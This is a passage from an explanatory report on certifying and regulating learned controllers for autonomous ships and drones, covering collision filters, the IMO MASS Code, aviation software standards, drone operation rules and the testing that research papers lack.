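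#### What a filter could have prevented

The July collision is the kind of accident a filter is meant to prevent, since a stalled boat is a stationary obstacle. If the BlackSea boat was travelling at 15 metres per second and could brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would have needed 15² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 75 metres to stop, or perhaps less to steer around the other boat.

This would have worked only if the filter had reliable data and could control the motors. If the moving boat relied on position reports from the other boats, the fault that stalled the Saronic boat might also have stopped its reports. If the filter was part of the external autonomy software, a communication failure could have kept its corrections from reaching the motors. An onboard filter with its own sensors and the final check on every command would avoid both problems. A filter on the stalled boat could not have moved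 it without a working engine.

A collision filter is poorly suited to the towing accident. Operators deliberately keep a towed boat close to another vessel, so they would probably have switched the filter off or set it to ignore the support boat. A better safeguard would be an interlock, a switch that physically prevents the engine from driving the boat while it is under tow. It would block an accidental command from a person as well as one from a faulty program.

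### The international code for autonomous ships

The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships in May 2026. The code, known as the MASS Code, took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the next steps:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The IMO's safety committee sets up a working group to plan a period of gathering experience with the code |
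| 2028 | Work on a mandatory version, based on that experience |
| By 1 July 2030 | The IMO adopts the mandatory version |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory version comes into force |

The code covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. These are generally ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. NOAA's research boat was far too small, and the treaty doesn't apply to warships. The code also leaves out nearly all the vessels researchers have used to test learned policies on the water, including Cui and colleagues' 17-ton vessel. The simulated container ship and tanker described earlier are closer to what it covers.

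#### What the code asks for

The MASS Code is goal-based, so it sets aims and leaves designers to show how their ship meets them. Its overall aim is for an autonomous ship to be as safe as a conventional one. It doesn't require a barrier function or any other particular method.

This aim is difficult to test by counting accidents. Suppose conventional ships have one serious collision every 500 ship-years. By the statistical rule of three, an autonomous fleet would need about 1,500 ship-years without a collision to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe, which would take ten ships 150 years. Designers will therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as risk assessments, simulations, near misses and violations of the COLREGs.

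Designers also need to state the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, which the international vocabulary for autonomous ships, ISO/TS 23860 (2022), calls the operational envelope. For a small cargo ship, the envelope might include waves of up to 3 metres, visibility of at least 1 kilometre and a working radio link. The draft MASS Code that went to the committee had separate chapters on operational context, risk assessment, the approval process and software principles, according to MarineLink's *MSC 111 Expected to Adopt MASS Code* (2026).

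If a ship can't stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have prepared. The ship might slow down, hold its position or head for open water. Drafts of the code used this concept too.

The accidents show how difficult it is to choose a safe fallback. The research boat was holding position when the motorboat hit it, and the Saronic boat was also stationary. Many of the filters and backup controllers described earlier treat stopping as safe, and their proofs usually assume that the other vehicles will cooperate or at least keep clear. A stopped vessel in traffic needs to be visible and should keep enough power in reserve to move out of the way.

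The code makes the master responsible for an autonomous ship at all times, even from ashore. However, a master can't predict what a neural network will do next by examining it during a voyage. A safety filter could help by alerting the master whenever it makes a large correction. Alerts from a filter that intervenes early would be especially useful, because a remote operator needs time to understand the situation.

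Autonomous ships must also follow SOLAS and the other mandatory IMO rules that apply to them, including the COLREGs. The COLREGs apply to vessels of every size, so boats outside the MASS Code must follow them too. US inland rules, which are very similar, apply on the American side of the Great Lakes. Both sets of rules require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing.

Two designers could build ships that respond differently to the same encounter and both claim to comply, unless there is an agreed ranking of duties like the one Lercher and colleagues propose.

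### Why learned software is hard to certify for aircraft

Aviation regulators have more experience approving safety-critical software. For large airliners, they expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years with a single aircraft.

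Developers must therefore also provide evidence about how they wrote the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, they trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. This works badly for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly a short sequence of multiplications and additions, so one test can exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as "turn away from an aircraft on the left".

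The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described how to check a neural network in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Developers first define the conditions in which the network will operate. They then show that the training data cover those conditions and that the network performs well on data that weren't used in training. Finally, they repeat the checks on the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

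Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this process easily because it has no fixed set of training data. The policy's actions determine which situations arise in training, and a simulator determines what happens next. A developer would need to show that the simulator is accurate and that training covered the situations that matter, including rare ones that a good policy normally avoids.

EASA's concept paper does not yet cover reinforcement learning, and it is limited to systems that assist people or work with them. A policy that flies a team of drones without a person approving its decisions would belong to a higher level of automation, which EASA left for later. EASA's first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, proposed in November 2025, have a similar scope.

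In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours starting with low-risk uses and building experience gradually. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods, so a manufacturer can't get a learned controller approved just by following it.

### Standards for the filter and the network

Run-time assurance can avoid some of these difficulties, because the developer can concentrate the strictest checks on the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. ASTM F3269, a standard whose current structure dates from 2021, describes how to build such a system around a complex function, which could be a neural network.

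The standard doesn't supply a backup, however, so the developer has to find one that suits the aircraft and show that the monitor switches to it early enough for it to work.

The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing the learned component itself. Their drafts concentrate on networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service. A policy trained by trial and error would again need additional methods.

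### Flying beyond the operator's sight

Rules on drone operations affect a team of drones before anyone examines its neural network. European rules divide drone flights into three categories. The "open" category is for low-risk flights, normally within sight of the pilot, and excludes autonomous operation. The "specific" category covers most flights beyond visual line of sight, and the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers.

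The usual assessment method, called SORA, assigns one of six assurance levels based on how many people are on the ground below and how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft. Level III corresponds roughly to one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to one per 10,000. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a drone meets these rates, an operator would need about 3,000 hours without a loss of control for level III and 30,000 for level IV. That is 9,000 and 90,000 flights of 20 minutes each. Operators can also use evidence about design, procedures and training, so they may not have to fly that many hours.

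In the United States, operators have generally needed a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond visual line of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. The proposal covered drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet (about 120 metres). Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted industry standards, instead of having the FAA certify each design as it traditionally has. The final rules may differ from the proposal.

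One part of the proposal raises the same problem as the Lake Erie collision. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some airspace they would have right of way over aircraft that don't. The pilots of those aircraft would then have to avoid small drones that are hard to see. Right of way does little to prevent a collision if the pilot hasn't noticed the drone, so a careful designer would add sensors that can detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting.

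### Policies that keep learning in service

Regulators distinguish a policy whose weights stay fixed in service from one that keeps changing. The FAA's roadmap calls the first kind "learned" and the second "learning". Regulators can approve a fixed policy once, and then approve each new version the developer releases. A policy that changes during every flight stops matching the version they approved.

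| Document | Does it allow learning in service? |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper and 2025 proposal | No, they cover models whose training has ended |
| FAA roadmap | Treats it as a separate problem and offers no approval method yet |
| ARP6983/ED-324 drafts | No, they cover training before entry into service |
| ASTM F3269 | Doesn't rule it out, if the monitor and backup keep the aircraft safe |

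Even under the last approach, the aviation authority has to approve the aircraft or its operation. The developer would also have to show that learning can't change the monitor, weaken the backup or use up computing time that the monitor and backup need.

The IMO describes an autonomous ship as one whose technology is "designed and verified" to act without human intervention. A policy that keeps changing after verification fits this description poorly.

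A fleet can still learn from experience without changing its policy in service. Its vehicles can record what happens, and engineers can use the recordings to train and test a new version ashore, then install it on every vehicle at once. This is slower, but it keeps the whole team on the same version. Methods such as GCBF+ assume that all neighbours run the same policy, which could no longer be relied on if each drone kept learning separately.

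### What research papers would have to add

Research papers report very little operating experience compared with what a regulator needs, which is understandable because they usually aim to show that a method can work. Shankar and colleagues report 51 landings, one of the larger sets of real trials described here. At their median times, those landings amount to about six minutes of descent. Level III of the European assessment would require about 3,000 hours if the operator relied on testing alone.

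Some papers come much closer to giving regulators what they need on operating limits. Krasowski and Althoff assume open sea, which an operator could turn into a rule about where the ship may sail. They also assume perfect data on the other vessel, which is harder to achieve. The operator would have to work out how large an error the method tolerates and what the ship should do when the error is larger.

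Researchers often measure how close vehicles come to each other, but rarely whether a human crew could see the unmanned ones. They could test this cheaply by asking people in ordinary boats to report when they first notice an unmanned vessel, in different waves and light. If a typical crew notices it at 100 metres and needs 200 metres to avoid it, the collision-avoidance policy can't rely on the crew giving way.

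The operator's role also needs testing. For every trial, researchers should report how often the operator intervened, which Cui and colleagues did not do. If the operator is remote, researchers should also record how long each alarm took to arrive, how long the operator took to respond, and what the vessel did in the meantime. They should include radio link failures in these trials and let the vessel use its fallback with other traffic nearby, because a vessel that stops safely in an empty test area may be in danger when a motorboat approaches at 20 knots.
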